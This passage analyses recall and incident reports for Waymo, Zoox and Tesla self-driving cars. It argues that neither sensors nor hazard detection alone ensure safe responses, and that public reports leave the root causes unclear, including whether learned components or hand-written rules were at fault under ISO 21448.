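Better hazard detection would not have helped the Waymo car, which had already detected its hazard, and stopping for every detected danger would not help a Tesla whose software did not detect that its view was poor. The Waymo and Zoox cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so extra sensors do not by themselves ensure a safe response. These cases do not settle whether Tesla's cars need more than cameras, because the three companies' cars met different hazards. For example, radar might detect a car hidden by glare, but it would not measure the depth of a flood.

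The vehicle counts do not show which company's cars are safer, because they are only the numbers of vehicles that used the software. The cases also range from a single smoke incident to nine crashes collected over several years. Tesla's cars have a driver, who may prevent a crash without anyone recording the software's mistake.

The public documents also do not show how much of the trouble came from learned components. The Zoox and Waymo recall reports both leave the field for the cause of the defect blank. Zoox investigated the root cause of its incident and discussed it with NHTSA, but its report does not give the result. If Waymo's car drove on because of a hand-written rule about fast roads, engineers could rewrite the rule, but if a trained planner had learned to keep moving, they might need new training examples and would have to check that the change did not make the car stop for harmless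 puddles. Under ISO 21448, either cause could count as a functional insufficiency, since the software may have worked as built.
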